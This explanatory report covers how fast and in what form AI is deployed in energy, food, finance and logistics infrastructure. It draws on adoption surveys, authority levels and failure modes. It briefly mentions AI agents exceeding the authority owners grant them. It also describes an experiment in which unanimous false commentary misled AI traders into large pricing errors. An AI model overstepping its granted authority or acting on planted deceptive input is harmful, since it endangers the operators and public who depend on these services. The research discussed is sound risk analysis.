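# Pacing and shaping AI deployment in critical infrastructure: energy, food, finance and logistics

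## What is critical infrastructure, and what does AI do in it?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would quickly endanger lives, the economy or public order, such as power grids, food supply chains, payment networks and ports. Many operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand or spot machines that are about to fail. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also been able to use language models, as well as AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools themselves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partners at home and in six other countries, lists efficiency, lower costs and better decisions among the benefits of AI. The dangers it lists include models that lose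 accuracy as a plant changes and software that bypasses a safety process. Governments and operators have to decide how quickly to introduce AI into these services and what to allow it to do.

### Which services count

Congress wrote the usual American definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition proved hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list of priority assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the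 top tier. Over the same years, US policy moved partly from listing sites to protecting functions, such as keeping electricity flowing whichever substation fails.

The functional approach suits AI better. If forty utilities rent the same forecasting model from one supplier, a study of what the power supply depends on should include that model, which an inventory of dams and substations will probably leave out.

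CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including energy, financial services, and food and agriculture. Logistics has no sector of its own, but most of it fits under transportation systems. Belonging to a sector carries few duties in itself. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service describes the federal role as largely coordinating voluntary partnerships with them. The Trump administration began to cut back these partnerships in 2025.

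The European Union attaches legal duties to its lists. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, network or system necessary for an essential service. Essential services are those crucial for vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers eleven sectors, and each member state had until 17 July 2026 to name the "critical entities" within them, meaning the companies and public bodies whose failure would do serious damage. Governments choose them by weighing each entity's number of users and market share, how far other sectors depend on it, and whether customers have an alternative.

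A companion law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), or NIS 2, covers cybersecurity and sorts organisations into essential and important entities. Large companies in energy, transport and banking are essential. Food businesses and couriers are listed in a second annex and normally count as important, unless a government names them as essential or as critical entities. According to *Sectors in Scope*, a summary from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, authorities supervise essential entities both before and after an incident, and important entities only afterwards. A food wholesaler that hands its ordering to an AI system will therefore usually come under cybersecurity supervision only after something has gone wrong.

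| Service | US sector | EU resilience directive | EU cybersecurity directive (NIS 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Energy, with nuclear reactors as a separate sector | Electricity, gas, oil, hydrogen, district heating and cooling | High criticality |
| Food | Food and Agriculture | Logistics, wholesale and large-scale industrial production only | Other critical sector |
| Finance | Financial Services | Banks, trading venues and clearing houses, exempt from most duties | High criticality |
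| Logistics | Mostly Transportation Systems | Air, rail, water and road transport | Transport: high criticality; post and couriers: other critical sector |

Finance has an exemption because EU financial law already has its own resilience rules. The gap is wider in food, where an ordinary farm falls within the American sector but outside both European lists.

### Office IT and operational technology

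Office IT stores and moves information such as emails, invoices and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, gives industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as examples, and notes that OT is used in all critical infrastructures. In announcing its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, NIST stresses that these systems have their own performance, reliability and safety requirements. An office worker who restarts a frozen laptop might lose ten minutes, but restarting the controller of a running turbine may stop the plant, and a wrong command may injure someone. Engineers use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm and "security" to mean protecting against intruders, and a system can have either one without the other.

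Engineers commonly describe the layers between a sensor and head office with the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. Suppose a transformer in a substation starts to overheat. At Level 0, a sensor registers the temperature. At Level 1, a local controller reads the sensor and automatically switches on a fan or cuts the power. Level 2 is the supervisory system that gathers readings from the controllers and shows them on the operators' screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the "historian", a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where managers plan budgets and schedule repair crews.

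CISA gives examples of AI at each of these layers. Sensors supply data for training models. Some newer controllers run small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state. On the supervisory system, models detect early signs of a fault and alert the operator. One layer up, models use the historian's records to predict when a part will need maintenance. Language models run mostly on the business networks, where they may work with data exported from the layers below. At lower layers, a person has less time to catch an error before the equipment responds to it.

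Finance doesn't fit this picture well. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a workshop funded by Microsoft, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found no example of AI in the financial sector's operational technology, either in use or expected. Bank software changes account balances and has little machinery to control. But a wrongly refused payment still affects the person at the till, and it happens as fast as a circuit breaker trips. Across the four sectors, the authority an owner gives a system is a better guide to what it can do than the layer where it runs.

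### Predictive models, language models and agents

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Automation is much older than the present wave of AI. Plants have long run on fixed rules, such as closing a valve when pressure passes a set limit, without anyone approving each action. An engineer can read these rules line by line. Developers train the newer systems on data instead of writing their rules.

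Predictive models are the oldest of these. They learn patterns from past records and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the chance that a pump will fail, or a score for a suspicious payment. Crichton and colleagues trace the use of AI for detecting anomalies in security logs to the 1990s. An operator can learn how often a model is wrong in ordinary conditions by comparing each forecast with what happened. This helps less with conditions that were not in the training data. A model can also become less accurate when the plant changes, a problem engineers call drift.

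Large language models produce text in response to a request in ordinary language. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can receive different answers, which is a drawback in a control room. Crichton and colleagues add that people find it hard to explain the outputs and to recognise false statements in them. They list possible uses such as customer chatbots, summaries of cyber threats and faster writing of code. In October 2024 they found no explicit example of generative AI, which includes language models, in operational technology. CISA's guidance from December 2025 still describes business networks as the typical place for language models.

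An AI agent uses one or more models, often a language model, to choose a series of actions and carry them out, such as querying a database, filing a work order and changing a setting. With a language model alone, a person has to act on a wrong answer before it causes harm, but an agent can act on it directly. CISA recommends error-checking that keeps an agent's outputs within expected bounds. This limits the damage, but somebody has to know in advance what the bounds should be.

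### Four steps of authority

The kind of AI does not settle how much power it has. A simple predictive model inside a controller may operate equipment by itself, while an owner may confine a sophisticated agent to writing suggestions. Authority rises in four steps:

1. Monitoring: the system observes and reports, for example by raising an alarm.
2. Advice: the system recommends a course of action and a person decides. This is advisory use.
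3. Action with approval: the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees.
4. Closed-loop control: the system's output changes equipment, accounts or orders without a person approving each action.

An AI system that advises and one that acts on approval look alike to the operator, who says yes or no in both cases. But an advisory system only needs to read data, and the operator carries out the decision through the usual procedures. A system that acts on approval already has a connection through which it can change things, and removing the approval step later may only take a new setting.

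*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) draws finer distinctions at the top of the scale. Its "human-in-the-loop" mode corresponds to action with approval. It divides closed-loop control into "human-on-the-loop", where a supervisor watches and can interrupt, and full automation, where nobody takes part in routine operation. It places "human-in-command" above all of these, with people setting the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for handing control back.

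They also propose which mode suits which task. Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds is fully automated, because people are too slow. Predictive maintenance and steady running need a human supervisor. Restoring service after a failure requires prior human approval, since a mistake could do major harm, and people take command in an unexpected crisis. The scheme recommends how operators should allocate authority and doesn't measure how they do so now. It does show that a task's speed can call for automation while its consequences call for human approval, since some of the fastest decisions on a grid are also among those with the widest effects. A supervisor's right to interrupt offers little protection in those cases, and CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Protection then has to come from limits built into the system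 beforehand.

### Where present uses stand

There is little public evidence about individual deployments. Crichton and colleagues, who worked largely from US agency reports, often could not tell whether a listed use was running, planned or merely feasible, or how many of the thousands of companies in these sectors had adopted it. The literature tends to describe types of use without naming the operators. Even at that level of detail, energy, finance, food and logistics are at quite different stages of AI use.

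In energy, AI has an established use in forecasting demand for power. The forecast is on the advice step as long as a person decides which power stations to run. It moves to a higher step if scheduling software uses it to issue instructions without review. Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that using AI to help control energy infrastructure in real time, with people in the loop, was still being considered.

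Fraud detection is the equivalent in finance. A model that flags a suspicious payment for an analyst is on the monitoring step. If the bank lets the same score block the payment automatically, the model moves up three steps to closed-loop control without any change to its code. A bank that "uses AI to detect fraud" could be doing either.

For food, Sharma and Pursiainen point to autonomous agricultural robots that work in open fields. A robot that steers itself and treats the crop without a person approving each movement is in closed-loop control, even if a farmer sets its task and can stop it. By contrast, one intelligent irrigation system that Crichton and colleagues cite was a prototype. Its developers had used data from real environments but had not tested it in a field. Field robots also fall into the gap between the American and European lists, because they are on a high step of authority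 but the European Union's resilience directive does not cover the ordinary farms that own them.

In logistics, Sharma and Pursiainen describe autonomous ships that navigate in real time. This is closed-loop control, even if a supervisor on shore can take over. Their general description of the technology is evidence of what these ships do, but it gives little information about how much cargo they carry. The European directive covers shipping companies but excludes their individual vessels, so regulators would have to oversee a ship's software through the company's duties.

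### Pacing and shaping

Pacing means governing how fast organisations adopt AI and how quickly its authority grows. Shaping means governing which tasks AI does, how much authority it has, who supplies it and what the fallbacks are when it fails. Suppose a grid company wants to install an AI dispatcher, a system that decides which power stations run and how much each produces. A regulator could pace the deployment by delaying it for two years, or shape it by admitting the system now only as an adviser, with human dispatchers still making every decision.

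Delaying the system for two years leaves the control room as it is but gives up any benefit the system would have brought, and it produces new evidence only if somebody uses the time to run tests. Admitting the system as an adviser gives the company a record of good and bad recommendations from the first day, but it also brings in the supplier, data connections and working habits that make a system harder to remove later. A regulator can combine the two by letting the system advise in the first year and act with approval in the second, and by considering closed-loop control only if the record supports it.

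Slowing the development of AI models and limiting data centres' electricity use are separate questions from how AI is deployed in critical infrastructure. Even if governments did both, a grid company could still install an existing model.

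## How fast is AI being adopted, and what sets the speed?

About a fifth of businesses in the United States and the European Union use AI in some form. The share is much higher in finance, where 86% of the British firms that answered a 2026 survey by their regulators used it. Only 2% of the firms that answered the survey's detailed questions had an AI agent with broad autonomy. Companies have brought AI into their offices quickly but, where anyone has measured it, have been much slower to give AI authority to act.

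### What the official surveys count

The US Census Bureau surveys a national sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, with 20% to 23% expecting to use it within six months. The survey question, partly reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, covers any use in the previous two weeks, so a haulier whose only AI is a chatbot that drafts job adverts counts as a user.

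In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its survey question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). In early 2025 about 9% of firms expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and close to that share did. Some of the rise to 17% in December must come from the broader question.

Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the rate is 50% to 60%. The weighted figure is the better guide for infrastructure, where a few large companies often provide most of a service.

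Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, asks enterprises with at least ten staff which AI technologies they use. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, the share using at least one rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, with 6.5 percentage points of that rise in the last year. In 2025 the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of enterprises. The 20% figure counts any use of AI, and Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a trade site's digest of the data, warns that it overstates how many firms run AI in core production.

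The British survey comes closest to measuring live operations. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Most respondents had at least one AI system in production, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The share using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024, and that the 2026 results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

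| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | National sample of businesses | Any business function, previous two weeks | 17–20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Eurostat | EU enterprises with ten or more staff | Any use of an AI technology | 20%, 2025 |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 UK financial firms | Any use; most had a system in production | 86%, 2026 |

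Estimates of AI adoption can depend more on which firms are surveyed than on when. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, alongside the regulators' figure of around 75% from a few months earlier. Larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so a survey that includes many small brokers and estate agents will produce a much lower figure than one of regulated banks and insurers.

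The British regulators also asked how much authority firms give to AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the full-survey respondents had deployed agents for decision support, which is the advice step. It also reports that 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous agents. A firm could report several types. Agents that act within predefined rules may already be in closed-loop control inside an operating envelope, so the share of firms that let AI act without asking someone each time could be far larger than the 2% that have set very wide limits.

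Few firms are ready to give AI agents the most sensitive tasks. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that still do not let AI decide trades on its own.

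### Thin data on food, logistics and energy

AI adoption is lower outside finance. The NC Department of Commerce reports that agriculture and transportation lag behind knowledge industries in the US, and Modern Distribution Management's *Census* places wholesale trade, which includes food distributors, below the national average. In Europe, Inzonex puts 2024 adoption at 11.2% in transport and storage, compared with 13.5% across all sectors.

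Eurostat's survey covers little of food production. The methodological note in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* shows that coverage starts at section C (manufacturing) of the EU's classification of industries, which leaves out farming (section A). Food factories are covered, but the headline figures group them with makers of furniture and machine parts. The "Transport and storage" category similarly combines parcel depots with railways.

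A utility that uses a chatbot for billing questions and one that uses a model to help dispatch power stations both count as AI "users", although only the second uses AI to help run the grid. A regulator who wanted to limit the growth of closed-loop control in ports, farms or substations would have no reliable baseline for measuring it.

### Supervisors are behind the firms they supervise

Financial regulators at least have surveys to draw on, though many don't run their own. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other authorities. The report found that 81% of the financial firms were adopting AI at some level, but only 14% regarded it as transformational for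 their strategy.

The finding that drew the most notice was that firms are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. Some 40% of firms placed themselves at one of the two most advanced stages of adoption, compared with about 20% of authorities, so "rate" here means the share of organisations and not the speed of adoption. A supervisor also doesn't need to use as much AI as a bank does to supervise that bank.

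Regulators' lack of data on AI adoption is harder to excuse. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports from the same study that only 24% of the authorities collect data on AI adoption in the industry, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years. It also reports that 69% of all respondents, and 76% of financial firms, rely on OpenAI, so a fault there could affect many of them at once.

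The Cambridge team notes that participation was voluntary, that firms rated their own progress, and that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Smaller institutions also make up a relatively high share of the sample, and 37% of the financial firms had fifty employees or fewer. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence about the largest banks, whose failure would matter most.

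### What speeds adoption up

Financial executives say they strongly fear falling behind on AI. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives by the consultancy PwC. In it, 70% said their company was already moving faster to stay competitive, and 77% said it still wasn't moving fast enough. Also, 77% said most of their AI investments were producing no measurable return. PwC sells advice on AI, so its findings call for some caution, but it has little to gain from reporting poor returns. Many firms seem to be buying AI because of what their rivals might do with it, before they have evidence from their own use.

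Cheap tools make AI easier to adopt. Of the firms in the Cambridge survey, 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative AI and agents. Cambridge's researchers suggest that ready-made models need less engineering than older machine learning. An operator that once had to hire data scientists and collect its own training data can now rent a general model and try it in an afternoon.

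Labour affects AI adoption differently from sector to sector. Almost eight in ten financial executives surveyed by PwC expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20% over five years, which suggests that the motive is saving on staff rather than difficulty finding them. Labour shortages matter more in physical work. Japan capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year from April 2024, and its government has promoted self-driving trucks partly to make up for the lost driving time. A shortage of AI specialists, however, slows adoption, and access to talent was already one of the two main barriers in Cambridge's 2020 survey.

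A company can also acquire AI without deciding to, for example when the vendor of a port's crane-scheduling software adds a predictive model in a routine update. Surveys don't isolate these cases, but they show a growing dependence on suppliers. DIGIT reports that third parties provided 39% of the AI systems in the British survey, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35%. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with only 24% for systems they had bought. A buyer without that understanding will find it hard to tell when an update has given a system more authority.

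Governments are also promoting adoption, and China has the most explicit targets. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 in six broad fields, ranging from industry to public administration. In September 2025, China's economic planning agency and energy regulator issued a companion plan for energy with more concrete goals. It calls for at least five specialised large models to be in deep use by 2027 in sectors such as power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with ten or more demonstration projects that others can copy and about a hundred typical applications.

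The two kinds of target create different incentives. An official can meet a penetration target with thousands of office chatbots, without changing how anyone runs a substation. Meeting a target of five models in deep use across the energy industry would bring AI much closer to operations.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has no numerical target for adoption. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as the bottleneck, and attributes this to causes including distrust of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. To encourage a "try-first" culture, it proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and calls for NIST to bring industries together on standards for their own fields, such as energy and agriculture. The standards are meant to remove hesitation about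 adopting AI, though they could also slow careless deployments.

### What slows it down

Much of the equipment in power stations and ports is older than the AI that vendors want to connect to it. NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) gives OT components a typical lifetime of ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office IT. A controller that a utility installed in 2020 may stay in use until the 2030s, and it may lack the processing power or network connection to work with a model. This slows the adoption of closed-loop control, where AI operates equipment directly, more than the adoption of AI that advises operators. For advice, the utility can run a model on a separate server, give it stored readings from the plant's historian database and show the results to an operator, without changing the controller.

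Certification also slows the adoption of AI in roles with more authority. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions such as emergency shutdowns, has four levels of required reliability, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three. Assessors approve a particular version of a system after examining how it behaves, so an operator that retrains its model may have to repeat part of the process.

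Integrating AI is difficult mostly because of messy data and old software. In the Cambridge survey, about 40% of financial firms named data availability and quality as an obstacle, more than named any other. The figure was 49% for traditional institutions and 34% for financial technology companies, which are usually younger. Among the vendors, 72% reported trouble with the quality and completeness of clients' data, and 46% with legacy systems and siloed data.

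Reliability is another concern. In an EY survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, reported in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 55% put agents' reliability or judgment among their top three barriers, and 99% had experienced at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the previous year. EY counted errors that someone blocked before they had any effect and did not measure severity, so the 99% figure doesn't show how dangerous the agents were.

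Liability gives managers a personal reason to be careful with AI. According to Legal 500, British regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, and the FCA expects senior managers to answer personally for AI systems. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities would place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. A bank that isn't sure it can recover its losses from a supplier has good reason to keep a person in charge of payments.

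### Is slow adoption the normal course?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known argument that constraints like these will continue to slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods from product development, adoption by individuals, and diffusion, the longer process in which organisations and laws change around a technology. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades. They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there have to test a system under the conditions in which they will use it.

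Their main evidence comes from an earlier study of about fifty systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer architecture behind today's language models. They also cite a tool from the American software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the model was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

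Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI adoption to electrification. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because the gains came only after they had reorganized the factory floor and the work to suit the motors.

This evidence has gaps when applied to infrastructure. Predictions about defendants are very different from forecasts of electricity demand, for which operators have long used machine learning. The sepsis case is also mixed evidence. The hospitals did learn the lesson Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but only after deployment, since hundreds of American hospitals had installed the tool before outside researchers published the test that exposed its weakness.

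In a reply titled *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argued that people don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals were already consulting chatbots on their own initiative. Others who expect fast change add that a capable enough AI, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own installation. They argue that it could read the manuals and use the existing software, as a new employee does, so the organisation would not need forty years of rearrangement.

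The two camps have since found some common ground. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They also agreed that AI must not control critical systems. They would have little reason to recommend this if slow diffusion were certain to keep AI out of those systems.

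Narayanan and Kapoor strengthened their case on reliability in 2026 with *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, written with Stephan Rabanser and others. They tested whether fourteen models behave consistently, withstand small changes in their instructions, and fail in predictable ways, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the finding describes the trend up to early 2026 and can't show whether reliability will keep lagging behind capability.

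The surveys from late 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Casual use has spread fast, as Alexander and his colleagues argued, and British financial firms have kept agents away from trades and payments, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. EY found less caution across a wider range of organisations, with 41% letting agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% letting them initiate financial transactions. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap is only suggestive. If British banks really are more cautious, supervision and liability are probably part of the reason, since the banks have access to much the same agents as everyone else.

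### Which brakes would better AI release?

Certification and liability rules are deliberate limits on how fast AI is adopted. They require, for example, that an assessor accept a safety system or that a bank answer for its AI agent's mistakes, and they stay in force however good the technology becomes. Better AI can still weaken them indirectly, by making them look unnecessary to the politicians and committees who could relax them. A bank's own rule that people decide on trades is also a deliberate limit, but the bank can drop it quickly.

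Controls designed to slow deployment also fail when nobody applies them. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

Untidy data, incompatible software and a shortage of specialists slow adoption by accident. Nobody chose them as protection, and AI is getting better at solving such problems. An agent that can read the documentation of a twenty-year-old database and write the code to connect it could cut a two-year integration project to a few weeks. Old equipment is also an accidental barrier, but a more durable one, because even with a better model the utility still has to pay for a new controller and shut down part of the plant to install it.

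Reliability falls between the two, because AI agents' mistakes are unintended but people decide how many are acceptable before an agent may act alone. Among organisations in EY's survey that could monitor their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if managers withheld authority because of errors and granted more once the errors seemed manageable.

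A grid company may use its AI dispatcher only as an adviser because a regulator requires it, in which case the arrangement will last until the regulator changes the requirement. The company may also do so because it hasn't managed to connect the dispatcher to its old control system, and that obstacle will last only until a person or an AI agent writes the software to connect them.

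## What can go wrong, and what does delay cost?

Once an operator connects AI to a live service, the service can fail in new ways. A model or supplier that many operators depend on may break, or similar models may all react the same way in a crisis. A model may meet conditions that its training data didn't contain. Staff may forget how to work without AI, and an AI agent may exceed the authority its owner gave it. Waiting avoids some of these dangers for a time, but it also gives up benefits, may leave defenders behind attackers, and gives institutions less practice in governing AI.

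### One fault, many operators

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of common-mode failure, although AI did not cause it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows computers and watches for intruders. On 19 July it sent out a routine update to Falcon's detection rules that contained a single faulty file. The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but it crashed more than eight million devices.

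CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of data fields. A new type of rule, introduced in February, had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied data for only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. Several live releases caused no trouble for the same reason. The July update contained a rule that did need the 21st value. Falcon tried to read it, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. The program that checked updates before release had passed this one because it, too, was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values.

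Withdrawing the update did not restore the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such updates in stages, starting with a small group, and give customers more control over when they install them.

The company stresses that the faulty rules were separate from Falcon's AI. But an AI supplier can also change thousands of customers' systems at once, and its tests can miss the input that triggers a fault. If the supplier hosts the model itself, it could restore the old version centrally, without anyone repairing crashed machines. The problem might take longer to notice than a crash, though, because a forecasting model that has become slightly worse still produces forecasts.

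Most respondents to the Cambridge survey already rely on the same AI supplier, OpenAI. In his 2026 lecture slides, Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects most financial institutions to end up running the same few models because only a handful of vendors work at the frontier. A supplier can also fail commercially. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, asks what operators would do if a fall in the AI market made an application unavailable overnight.

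### Similar models under stress

Shared models can cause trouble even when they work as designed. If several banks' models were trained on similar data, they may all sell the same asset on the same morning, and each sale lowers the price for the others. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* to argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. They expect crises to become more severe and to unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

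In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave alike. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest reflected the models' other habits, such as their reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions. These habits were correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from rival suppliers may protect a market less than one would hope. The seven models yield only 21 pairs, which is a small basis for a general rule.

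The correlation matters because independent errors tend to cancel out and shared errors don't. For *N* traders, the variance of their average error (how widely it scatters) is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single trader's errors and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.002, while ten of these models would leave it at about 0.011.

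A simulated market mixed AI traders with others who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The result reversed when every AI trader received the same false commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary was unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the test resembles a coordinated deception more than ordinary bad news.

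Some evidence, however, suggests that AI models herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals chose between trusting their private information and following the crowd. The models relied on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore what they know and act on other people's trades, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

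The two findings are compatible. Hansen and Lee measured copying, but models that ignore one another can still sell together if they process the same news in the same way. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this kind of uniformity. No experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026).

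Agents can also bring down an institution by protecting themselves, even if they don't copy one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen AI depositors who could leave their money in or withdraw it over twelve rounds. The bank was sound if they stayed, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a discount. The bank failed in 77% of runs. When the depositors could form coalitions that bound them to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

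Fu and colleagues chose settings in which either outcome was possible and used the same model for every depositor in a simulation, so the 77% is not a forecast for real banks. People also run on banks. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. The more useful finding is that different rules made the bank much safer with the same models.

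All these experiments concern finance, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields behave the same way. Something similar might happen on a power grid if thousands of batteries run by similar models all started charging when the price dropped.

### Conditions the model has never met

A model trained on ten years of electricity demand will usually forecast an ordinary day well. If a record heatwave coincides with the loss of a major transmission line, the scheduling software will still act on the model's forecast, and too few power stations may be ready when demand peaks. Sharma and Pursiainen write that an AI system in a truly new situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Because other services need electricity and communications, a failure in either can spread far beyond where it began.

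Their argument is conceptual, but Hansen and Lee measured a small example in an experiment. The models did well when a green signal suggested that an asset was valuable and a red one that it wasn't. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models made very few rational decisions, although the signals carried the same information. A similar problem could arise in a power plant if a contractor installed a sensor that reports a closed valve with the code that used to mean open.

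Good performance in normal times can make this danger worse. Danielsson's slides call this "wrong-way risk": people trust AI more as it performs well in ordinary conditions, but it has learned little about rare and extreme ones. An operator who extends a model's authority after each quiet year will have given it the most authority by the time a crisis arrives. The model may also give no warning that it can't handle the new conditions. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, points out that the model's outputs can still look plausible.

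### Operators who no longer know how

Staff can lose their skills without anyone deciding that they should. Corsaro describes how operators get used to a system's recommendations until it makes the decisions in practice, though its official role is still only to advise. At a grid company, the dispatchers who used to plan the day's generation by hand would retire, and their successors might never have done it. The company would still have a written procedure for working without the AI, but nobody who had practised it. Sharma and Pursiainen note that people improvise in a crisis by drawing on what they have done before, and these dispatchers would have little relevant experience.

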